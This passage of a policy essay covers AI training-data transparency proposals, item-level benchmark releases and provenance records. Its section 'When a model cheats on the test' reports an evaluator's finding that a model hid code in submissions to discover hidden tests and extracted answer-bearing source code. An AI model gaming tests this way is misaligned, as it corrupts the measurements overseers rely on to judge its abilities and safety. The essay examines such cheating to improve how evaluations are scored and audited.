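Rights change after a developer has collected a work. A licence expires, an author sells the rights to a publisher, a copyright lapses, or an owner who had no objection later opts out. Critics of itemised lists can fairly say that the rights information would be out of date within months and that nobody could keep billions of entries current.

The best reply is that nobody has to, because a *MILD* record is dated and can be limited to what the developer found that day. If the page had a copyright notice, the record can include it. A publisher that bought the rights last week can still find the work by its code. The record may still name the wrong owner, because many websites repost other people's pictures, and a record copied from such a site would credit the reposter. The field is safe to use as a clue to the owner, but it would be a bad basis for deciding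 whom to pay.

The objection about personal data is more serious. Titles and addresses can reveal personal information even without the content, as when a forum post's title mentions an illness and its address includes the writer's username. Anyone could search a public list for a name. The list could also keep the title and address of a page that its author has deleted, which could help people find a copy in a web archive. If the developer had unknowingly collected illegal images, people could use the list to find them.

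One of *MILD*'s own examples shows this difficulty. MS-Celeb was a collection of photos of people's faces, gathered without their consent, which Microsoft later withdrew. *MILD* suggests that publishing the photos' source addresses would have made it possible to identify the people and inform them sooner. That is true, but the addresses would also have allowed strangers to identify them.

One answer is to list items that contain personal information only by their codes. A woman who has a copy of her photo could still look it up, but a stranger who knows only her name could not. This works less well for short texts. If an item consists of a known name and a seven-digit phone number, a program can hash the name with each of the ten million possible numbers within seconds and find the one on the list. Codes also don't help people who don't know which photos of them are online. A search service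 can reduce some of these problems by controlling what it displays. The search tool for ROOTS, the corpus used to train the open model BLOOM, masks details such as email addresses in its results.

The objection is therefore strong against a public catalogue with every field filled in, but much weaker against a service that lets people look up their own works and data. Most proposals before legislators are vague about which of these they would require.

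### The European Parliament's itemised list

The European Parliament comes closest to asking for a complete list. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, its resolution of 10 March 2026, calls for developers to provide an itemised list of every copyright-protected work they used in training. The same duty would apply, with the necessary changes, to later uses such as fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while answering a question. Because these lookups happen continually, Parliament also wants crawlers to identify themselves to website operators and companies to keep detailed records of their crawling.

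The European Parliament approved the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its record of the procedure. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the law. The phrase about the itemised list appears in a recital, which gives reasons, while the paragraph that asks the Commission to act on transparency uses the looser term "source documentation". That paragraph would have developers send the documentation to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. The recitals suggest that this office could then notify the copyright owners. This arrangement would suit an illustrator better than a public file of 18 terabytes and would expose less personal data.

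The two passages also differ on trade secrets. The recital says that mere information about third-party content isn't a trade secret under EU law, but the later paragraph asks the Commission to take trade secret protection into account.

Restricting the list to copyright-protected content makes it harder to produce. Since copyright arises automatically, most articles, photos and blog posts on the web are probably protected. A developer would have to sort billions of items into protected and unprotected ones, and would still have to list nearly all of them. *MILD* avoids this sorting by proposing a list of all third-party items.

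The resolution's most forceful proposal is that if a developer doesn't fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. A rightsholder who won on that basis could also recover reasonable legal costs. The presumption would remove much of the advantage that developers now get from keeping poor records. It could also be harsh on a developer that made an honest mistake in a few entries out of billions, depending on what "fully" means. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that technology companies call the burden of the resolution as a whole crippling.

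### Use records and subpoenas in the United States

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act first proposed a public record and later something narrower. According to her office's December 2025 summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, developers, operators and distributors would have to "publish a Training Data Use Record and an Inference Data Use Record". Records for systems that continuously use new content would need monthly updates, and the Federal Trade Commission could impose fines. The summary doesn't specify what a record must contain, so a record could list each work or give only a page of general description.

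The record is missing from the discussion draft that followed in March 2026. Instead, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a subpoena that copyright owners could use and a rule that unauthorised training is not fair use. The draft still gives some developers a strong reason to keep detailed records. Under the U.S. Senate's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a model made by distillation would count as containing the copyrighted material behind its source model. Its developer could avoid this by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the model was "developed exclusively using authorized materials". A summary of the training data seems unlikely to be enough to show that.

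The bill was still a discussion draft in late April 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that its core provisions, including the one on fair use, would do lasting damage to American technological leadership.

The subpoena comes from a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (TRAIN Act, 2025), which aims to help owners determine "which of their copyrighted works have been used in the training" of AI models. An owner who declares a good-faith belief that a developer used her work can ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena. The developer must then hand over the training material, or records sufficient to identify the works "with certainty", according to PPC Land's *Senate introduces bill requiring AI companies to disclose copyright use*. PPC Land's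 *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* adds that the owner must keep what she receives confidential, and that a developer who doesn't comply is presumed to have copied the work.

This avoids most of the problems of a public list. Competitors see nothing, strangers can't search for names, and nobody has to classify works that no one asks about. But the developer could answer with certainty only if it had item-level records or a searchable copy of its data, so the bill would in effect require it to keep one or the other, but not to publish it. The bill would also put the work on the owner. A publisher with a legal department could handle that routinely, but an illustrator would have to suspect a particular developer, file a request and repeat this for every other company.

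An earlier version of the TRAIN Act, from 2024, expired without becoming law. The current Senate bill dates from July 2025 and the House version, H.R. 7209, from January 2026. The act was still pending in August 2026, according to The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

Another Senate bill, S.3813, would require developers to give notice, 30 days before a commercial release, of the copyrighted works they used, with penalties of up to $2.5 million a year. AI CERTs (2026) reports that the bill had not had a hearing by mid-May and that Re:Create, an advocacy group, thinks it would weaken fair use and discourage research. Its sponsor, Adam Schiff, had proposed a similar bill in 2024 that would have required "a sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works used", as quoted by the law firm Finnegan. This wording is almost the same as that of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's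 experience suggests that "sufficiently detailed" can end up meaning a description by category.

### The debate in the United Kingdom

The UK has no bill with comparable wording, but in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asks for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work". This test is more useful than the EU's "sufficiently detailed" because it specifies who must be able to use the information. A description by category would fail the test for an artist with a few pictures on a small website.

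The government replied to the petition on 27 August 2026. It agreed that greater transparency can help rightsholders assert their rights, but didn't commit to a legal duty. It is reviewing how creators can control the use of their work online, including "best practice on input transparency", and will consider the petition's proposal in that review. It said any requirement would have to be useful in practice, "workable and proportionate". The petition had 10,812 signatures in early September, far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate, and was due to close on 29 October.

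Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee on communications, had already criticised this approach in May. She wanted statutory requirements for large developers and said that best practice wouldn't "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement", News Anyway reports. She is probably right about compliance, because many developers have fallen short of even the EU's binding rules.

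A legal duty to disclose might still not produce an item-by-item list. In December 2025 a government working group was considering what such a duty could include, and News Anyway gives training data summaries and disclosures about crawlers as examples. These would help a large publisher see who visits its site, but they would not tell an illustrator whether a developer had kept her drawing.

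## The view that evaluation results should be released item by item

People learn what a finished model can do mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They couldn't learn this from a list of its training data, even a complete one.

Researchers who study measurement complain that models can get the same average benchmark score for very different reasons. A model may fail a question because it lacks the skill or because the answer key is wrong. It may pass because it reasoned well, because the wording revealed the answer, or because the question was in its training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points to high scores on MMLU-Pro, a popular exam for language models, which could come from better models, questions that have become too easy, or contamination. The averages alone don't show which. The paper also mentions RealToxicityPrompts,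 a test of offensive output that could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Exam designers have long used two statistics to find bad questions, and both require a separate score for each question. Item difficulty, *p*, is the average share of the maximum score that test-takers earn on a question, so despite the name, a higher *p* means an easier question. Item discrimination, *r*, is the correlation between the score on one question and the score on the rest of the test. It is high when test-takers who do well on the rest of the test also do well on the question, and negative when they do worse on it than weaker test-takers.

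Suppose five models take a test of five true-or-false questions. In this invented table, a 1 means that the model's answer matched the key.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| **Difficulty *p*** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | |
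| **Discrimination *r*** | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.87 | |

Three of the five models got question 5 right, so *p* is 3/5, or 0.6. To find *r*, we leave question 5 out and add up each model's other answers, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If *x* is a model's score on question 5, *s* is its score on the rest, and *x̄* and *s̄* are the averages of these over all five models, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²] = −3 / √(1.2 × 10) = −0.87

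Questions 2 and 5 are equally difficult, but the two strongest models got question 2 right and question 5 wrong. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the answer key. Models B and C both averaged 60%, but correcting the key swaps the ones and zeros in the last column, which raises B to 80% and lowers C to 40%.

In real data, a negative *r* can also mean that the question tests a skill the rest of the exam doesn't, or that the strongest models have learned the same error. A high *r* doesn't prove that a question is good, because a leaked question would discriminate very well if the strongest models happened to be the ones that had trained on its answer. The two statistics are mainly useful for deciding which questions an auditor should read first.

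### What the OpenEval archive shows

To show that such analysis is practical, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received.

That is about 67 responses per item on average, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 before the usual statistical test can distinguish it from zero, so a discrimination of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Datasets with more models are much more useful for finding bad questions.

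One of these is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. The researchers examined 567 of its questions, using the results of 66 models from before November 2023. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. Discrimination was lowest among the hardest questions. The models averaged less than a fifth of the marks on 144 questions, whose mean discrimination was −0.02. Random guessing would earn about a quarter, since each question has four options. Models that did well on the rest of the exam evidently had no advantage on them. Some of these questions may have been too hard for the models of the time, but wrong keys, misleading wording or replies in a format the grader didn't accept could produce the same pattern. Finding the cause requires reading the questions and replies.

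MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with more answer options and an extra review by experts. For this exam the researchers used 1,000 questions and 72 models from after June 2024. On 373 questions the models earned at least 80% of the marks on average, and on another 22 every model had the same score, so those questions couldn't separate the models. The MMLU-Pro questions discriminated between models better than MMLU's at every level of difficulty, which was the aim of the revision. But the researchers used different groups of models for the two exams, so the comparison can't prove that the revision caused the improvement.

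The estimates for MMLU-Pro were fairly stable. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from a larger pool of 122 models, the new estimates had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. But models aren't as independent of each other as human exam-takers are. Many share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so a whole family can make the same mistake on a question.

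The finding about bAbI, the set of small reasoning puzzles, is more surprising. The researchers took about a thousand puzzles meant to test the same kind of deduction and looked for groups of puzzles on which the same models tended to succeed. They found three groups, divided mostly by answer. The answer to 326 of the 329 puzzles in one group was "wolf", and the answer to all 240 in another was "sheep". The models therefore probably differed partly in their tendency to name a certain animal. A model that answers "wolf" because it associates wolves with fear would do well on the first group without any deduction, and its correct answers would still raise its average score for reasoning.

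### A common format for results

Outsiders can read the item-level results a developer publishes for one new model, but they can't calculate a question's discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones) from those results alone. They need many models' results on the same questions, and evaluators store these in incompatible ways. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format and a shared repository, which already covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results converted from 31 different formats.

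| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether the result comes from a test run or from a published paper or leaderboard |
| Model | The developer and name of the model, and the service or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary |
| Results | Each score, its range and uncertainty, and whether a lower score is better |
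| Single items | An optional companion file with the results of individual questions |

The companion file has one line per item, and each line can include the reference answer. If the item is a long task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), the line can hold the whole transcript. Converters translate the logs of three widely used evaluation programs into this format, so evaluators don't have to retype their results.

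Batzner and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model whose published MMLU scores include 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that turns questions into prompts and grades the replies. Someone who saw only the two averages might suspect a mistake or even dishonesty. The configuration would show that the harnesses differed, and the companion files would show which questions they scored differently.

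Much of this information is missing from existing results. In 98% of the repository's rows, the service that ran the model is unknown or absent. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of rows include the temperature. Since the companion file is optional too, the repository's size is weak evidence of how many evaluators release results item by item.

Item-level results can reveal faults that look like poor performance. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks on three models and compared the results, item by item, with those from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. On one reasoning test, the replies from the open model Pythia in HELM's results were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia did reply and scored low but above zero. A reader who saw only HELM's average would have concluded that Pythia couldn't solve the puzzles. On another test, the same recipe had selected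 different examples in the two runs, so the averages weren't comparable.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Faulty averages do more harm when companies use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

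| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse scenario that the test is about |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how graders scored the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
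| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Only one of STREAM's 28 criteria covers individual test items. Under it, the developer should publish at least one question with a sample answer and, for full credit, say whether the example is typical of the test. STREAM is therefore mostly a standard for better summaries, and a developer could meet all of it without publishing any item-level scores. The one example is still valuable because it lets readers judge whether the test covers textbook facts or practical laboratory advice.

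In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. For 16 of these, at least one report gave some or all of the required information about at least one test. They found no good example for the other seven. None of the three reports included a sample question.

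Leaving out the questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report described a set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", and Reed and colleagues note that readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or planning and reasoning. A high score would be much more worrying if they required planning and reasoning.

Details about question format can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When they ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores in OpenAI's report may have reflected the limit of the easier test, and a reader could have taken them as evidence that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

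These reports are all from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, so they don't show how developers report now. Reed and colleagues say their overall impression is that reports are becoming more detailed. They also deliberately chose companies that were already among the most open about such tests.

### What audits of single tasks have changed

The best evidence for inspecting individual items comes from programming and mathematics, where auditors have examined three leading benchmarks. Their findings led OpenAI to stop recommending two of the benchmarks and Epoch AI, a research group, to correct the third.

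SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI built the collection in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, so it should have had unusually few flawed tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests checked fixes for three faults, but the description covered only one.

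That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement may therefore have been in tasks that a competent programmer could fail through no fault of their own. The auditors found these tasks by looking for repeated failures, which required a record of each attempt.

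The records also revealed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't specify. A later version of the software had introduced that option. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

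OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Auditors used an automated system to search the tasks, the models' attempts and their failure records for problems, and it flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher who made the final decisions in the automated review judged 200 to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249.

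The top score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. The best model must then have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count of broken tasks. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because a common flaw was tests so incomplete that a half-finished repair could pass. Others might come from lucky guesses or leaked answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

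OpenAI, which has criticized SWE-bench Verified, has an interest in how people read these benchmarks because its own models compete on them. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because the others haven't passed checks on its systems, so even the averages from two careful evaluations may cover different tasks.

The third case is FrontierMath, Epoch's own collection of very hard mathematics problems. The problems are unpublished, which protects them from contamination but keeps most mathematicians from checking them. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch released a corrected set of 338 problems after addressing errors in 42% of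 the original ones.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected set, but the order of the models stayed much the same. This is a point in favour of averages, because a benchmark with errors in two fifths of its problems still showed roughly which model was best at mathematics. However, its scores understated how close the models were to solving all such problems. Companies making safety decisions more often need to know whether a model has reached a certain level of ability than which model is best.

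### When a model cheats on the test

Even when the questions are sound, a result can depend on how the evaluator scores individual runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate draws on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

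METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate changed enormously depending on how METR treated those runs.

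| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

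There are reasonable arguments for more than one rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats. A company that wants a model it can trust to write code should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might give it some credit, since finding a hole in the test environment also takes skill. If evaluators published each run with its score and a label for cheating, readers could apply the rule that suits their purpose. They would also need the transcripts to check the labels, because it isn't always clear whether a shortcut was allowed.

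Item-level records wouldn't have made this measurement fully reliable. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI.

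### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified clearly illustrates the risk that public test material will end up in training data. Releasing item-level results increases that risk, because a correct response reveals the answer. A developer might keep the original answers out of its training data and still collect thousands of successful transcripts from the web.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy causes problems too. Developers who know exactly which items a test contains can remove those items from their training data, and outsiders can look for signs that they didn't. Disclosure helps developers who want to avoid contamination but does little to stop one who doesn't mind it. The same is true of canary strings, unusual codes that test designers put in their files so that developers can recognise the files and filter them out. OpenAI recommends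 strict filtering for these codes and password protection for test files.

The paper's own safeguards also have limits. In a hold-out design, the evaluator publishes part of the test and keeps the rest private. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, it may have been trained on those questions. With 200 questions in each part and scores of 80% and 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points. The 15-point gap would be good evidence of such training, but a five-point gap could easily be chance.

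Under a staged release, the evaluator publishes everything after a delay, such as one round of testing. Publishing a test does less harm than it used to, because tests quickly become less useful anyway. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and by then the test had much less value left to protect. The delay is a bigger problem for people who have to decide now whether to use or restrict a new model, since the records may arrive after the decision.

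With verified access, researchers register and agree to conditions before they see the items. This helps researchers but excludes the general public, and one person's leak can undo the restriction. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well its safeguards would work over time.

For many purposes, a simpler compromise would be to keep the test secret but publish a table like the invented one above. The evaluator would give each item a number and add the settings and any label for cheating. This would reveal much more than an average and give a developer almost nothing to train on. The invented table contains only ones and zeros, yet it was enough to find the faulty question and to distinguish the two models that looked equal on average. Outsiders could calculate each item's difficulty and discrimination and ask the evaluator to check suspicious items. They would still have to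 trust that the scores came from the stated model, and they couldn't have discovered the pattern in bAbI this way, because that required the answers.

Some tests avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, allowing one attempt per problem. It lists every problem that anyone has solved. For its own runs, it also names the model and links to the proof and the full transcript where these are public. As of 29 October 2026, all the solutions were newer than the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated. This is close to the release that the measurement researchers want, but each problem loses its value as a test once someone publishes the solution.

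### Hazardous questions and cost

Tests of dangerous knowledge need more care, because a good answer to a question about biological weapons may be useful to someone who wants to build one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers black out the dangerous parts. In their sample question, about how to enhance a pathogen through genetic modification, the pathogen and the characteristic are hidden, but readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol. If even this reveals too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report.

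Redaction works well for one example but poorly for thousands of transcripts, since the hazardous part is usually the answer itself. A table of scores would be safer, but it would need neutral item numbers, because a label such as "step 4, purification" would reveal which stages of the work the model can help with. For these tests, it seems right to publish the scores and one redacted example, and to share the full records only with vetted experts.

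Cost is a weaker objection, at least for ordinary tests. Evaluators have already paid for the responses, so they don't have to run the model again to release them. If each of OpenEval's 10.7 million responses took up two kilobytes, the archive would need about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Keeping results private also costs money, because others must repeat the work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding agent tests, which are much more expensive.

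Checking the records before release takes more effort than storing them, because agent transcripts may contain passwords, personal data or confidential code. If an evaluator ran 500 tasks 64 times each and someone spent ten minutes on every transcript, the review would take more than 5,300 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Programs can do much of the screening, and an evaluator could release scores for all runs but transcripts for only a sample. Audits are also expensive. OpenAI's review of 138 tasks required at least 828 assessments by engineers, which few universities could pay for. Published scores would at least let them focus on the questions most likely to be wrong.

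## The view that provenance should be recorded while a model is built

People who want provenance recorded during development argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) tried to reconstruct it for four open models. They spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and still missed much of its history. They then built a system of AI agents that searches official papers, model cards and code for links to other models and datasets. It found 1,060 links that a separate AI check confirmed, including some that the models' own developers hadn't known about. That was more than three times as many as the best general-purpose system they tried.

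One of the four was DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the main text of its paper, OpenAI's models generated the training data. An appendix also mentions data from another of the institute's tools, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Someone who read only the main text would have attributed part of the data to the wrong company.

Haste is a more ordinary cause of poor records. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) quotes a machine learning engineer at a startup who said "we usually deprioritize documentation" and reported then spending a lot of time explaining the work to others.

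Poor records matter most when a fault turns up years later. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues looked for medical models that the discovery might affect (*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, 2024). PLIP, a model for pathology images, had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering, and at least four published healthcare models relied on PLIP. Nobody has shown that the 32,000 included any of the illegal images. Finding the four models took more than 60 hours of reading, but a computer could have searched machine-readable records in seconds.

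### The AI bill of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies adopted the idea so they could find every program containing a faulty component. An AI bill of materials adds datasets and models to the list. In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a base model called Alder on medical text and calls the result Birch.

| Entry | What it holds | Birch's record |
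|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Source, licence, processing and hash | 40,000 radiology reports, licensed from a hospital, names removed; 7c1e… |
| Base model | Name, version and hash of the weights | Alder 2.1; a93f… |
| Code | The training program and its software libraries | Training script 4.2; 0d6b… |
| Settings | Choices such as the number of passes | 3 passes, 16 examples at a time |
| Environment | The software container and hardware | Container 51bb…, eight graphics chips |
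| Outputs | The new model, logs and measurements | Birch 1.0; e20d… |

The hashes link such records into a chain. If Alder's record lists a93f… as an output and Birch's lists it as an input, both refer to the same file, whatever the companies call it. If nobody recorded a step, a later record will list an input that no earlier record lists as an output, so a reader can at least see that a record is missing.

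The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and companies often choose it for tracking licences and origins. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, is more popular for managing software vulnerabilities. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, but only 11 of these are compulsory. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write it, preferred a short list because they thought people wouldn't fill in a complete one. Some important fields are free text, so a developer can still describe its training in one vague sentence.

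Besides recording an entry for each dataset, a pipeline could save lists of the items that enter and leave each filter. These lists would show an illustrator whether the developer kept a particular drawing, which the dataset entries don't show.

### How AIBoMGen records a training run

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, makes the platform that trains the model responsible for the record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe the process:

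1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings.
2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, a computer that the platform controls.
3. The worker downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container, noting the software and hardware it uses.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists the hashes in a signed file, called an attestation.
5. It writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, signs it and stores everything.

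Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures. To check a file, they upload it with the attestation, and the platform compares the hashes.

The engineer can't skip the record or run other code on the worker. This protects the record but limits the platform to approved TensorFlow programs for classification (predicting a category) and regression (predicting a number) from tables or images, so it couldn't train a chatbot.

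Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran these tests on one computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. They give the models' file sizes but not their parameter counts. The training jobs were evidently tiny compared with a frontier run.

Hashing should still be practical at that scale. A single processor hashing one gigabyte per second would take 50 hours to process 180 terabytes of text, roughly the size of Inkling's data if it were all text. A hundred processors would take half an hour. Fitting a frontier developer's constantly changing code into a fixed workflow would be much harder.

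The team also reports that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to stored files, as one would expect from hashing. The platform doesn't detect a dataset that someone poisoned before uploading it, because it checks the data's structure but not their quality or the uploader's intent.

### What a signature shows

To sign a model or its record, the signer uses a private key to compute a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. A hospital that downloads Birch can therefore detect whether somebody swapped the weights before they arrived.

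A signed record can still be false. Suppose an employee names a folder of pirated novels "licensed_books". The platform would hash the folder correctly and sign an accurate statement that it trained the model on those files, but the licence information would be false. A neutral platform's signature is still stronger evidence than the developer's, because the platform observed the training, while the developer's signature proves only who made the claim.

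AIBoMGen also doesn't record how a model was trained before it reached the platform. Engineers supply the starting model, so a company could train it elsewhere on undisclosed data, upload it and run one short training pass. The resulting record would be valid and would include the uploaded model's hash, but none of its earlier history. To learn that history, a buyer would have to insist on a record for the starting model too.

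### A chain of three models

Suppose a third company sends 200,000 medical questions to Birch over the internet and trains its own model, Cedar, on the answers. All three companies keep signed records.

| Link | What the records hold | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder to Birch | The hash of Alder's weights | Well, because it matches an output in Alder's record |
| Birch to the answers | Birch's name and the dates of the questions | Weakly, because Cedar's developer has no copy of Birch's weights to hash |
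| The answers to Cedar | The hash of the file of answers | Well, because the file is an input to Cedar's training |

The middle link is weak because Birch's owner may update the model without changing its name. The owner could fix this by signing each batch of answers together with the hash of the current weights. But if Birch's terms forbid training on its answers, Cedar's developer has a reason to discard the signatures. If the developer bought the answers from a vendor as "expert medical dialogues", it may not know where they came from. Cedar's record would then trace the answers only as far as the vendor, even though every signature in it was valid.

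Real chains often run through data in this way. Of the 1,654 confirmed links in the wider network that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, only 28 involved one model inheriting another's weights. Another 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. A record that named only the base model would miss all 350.

Such links can be very indirect, as in the case of SmolLM3, a small open model. Meta's Llama 3 rated web pages for their educational value. Developers trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to select pages for a mathematics dataset, and SmolLM3 was trained on that dataset. Llama's licence forbids using its output to improve most other language models, but it is unclear whether this covers ratings. The selected pages need not contain any text written by Llama, so searching them would not reveal the connection.

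Good records also help developers who want to respect such terms. The Olmo 3 team used a dataset built with several models and kept only the reasoning examples that Llama had not helped produce. That would have been very difficult without knowing which model produced each example.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

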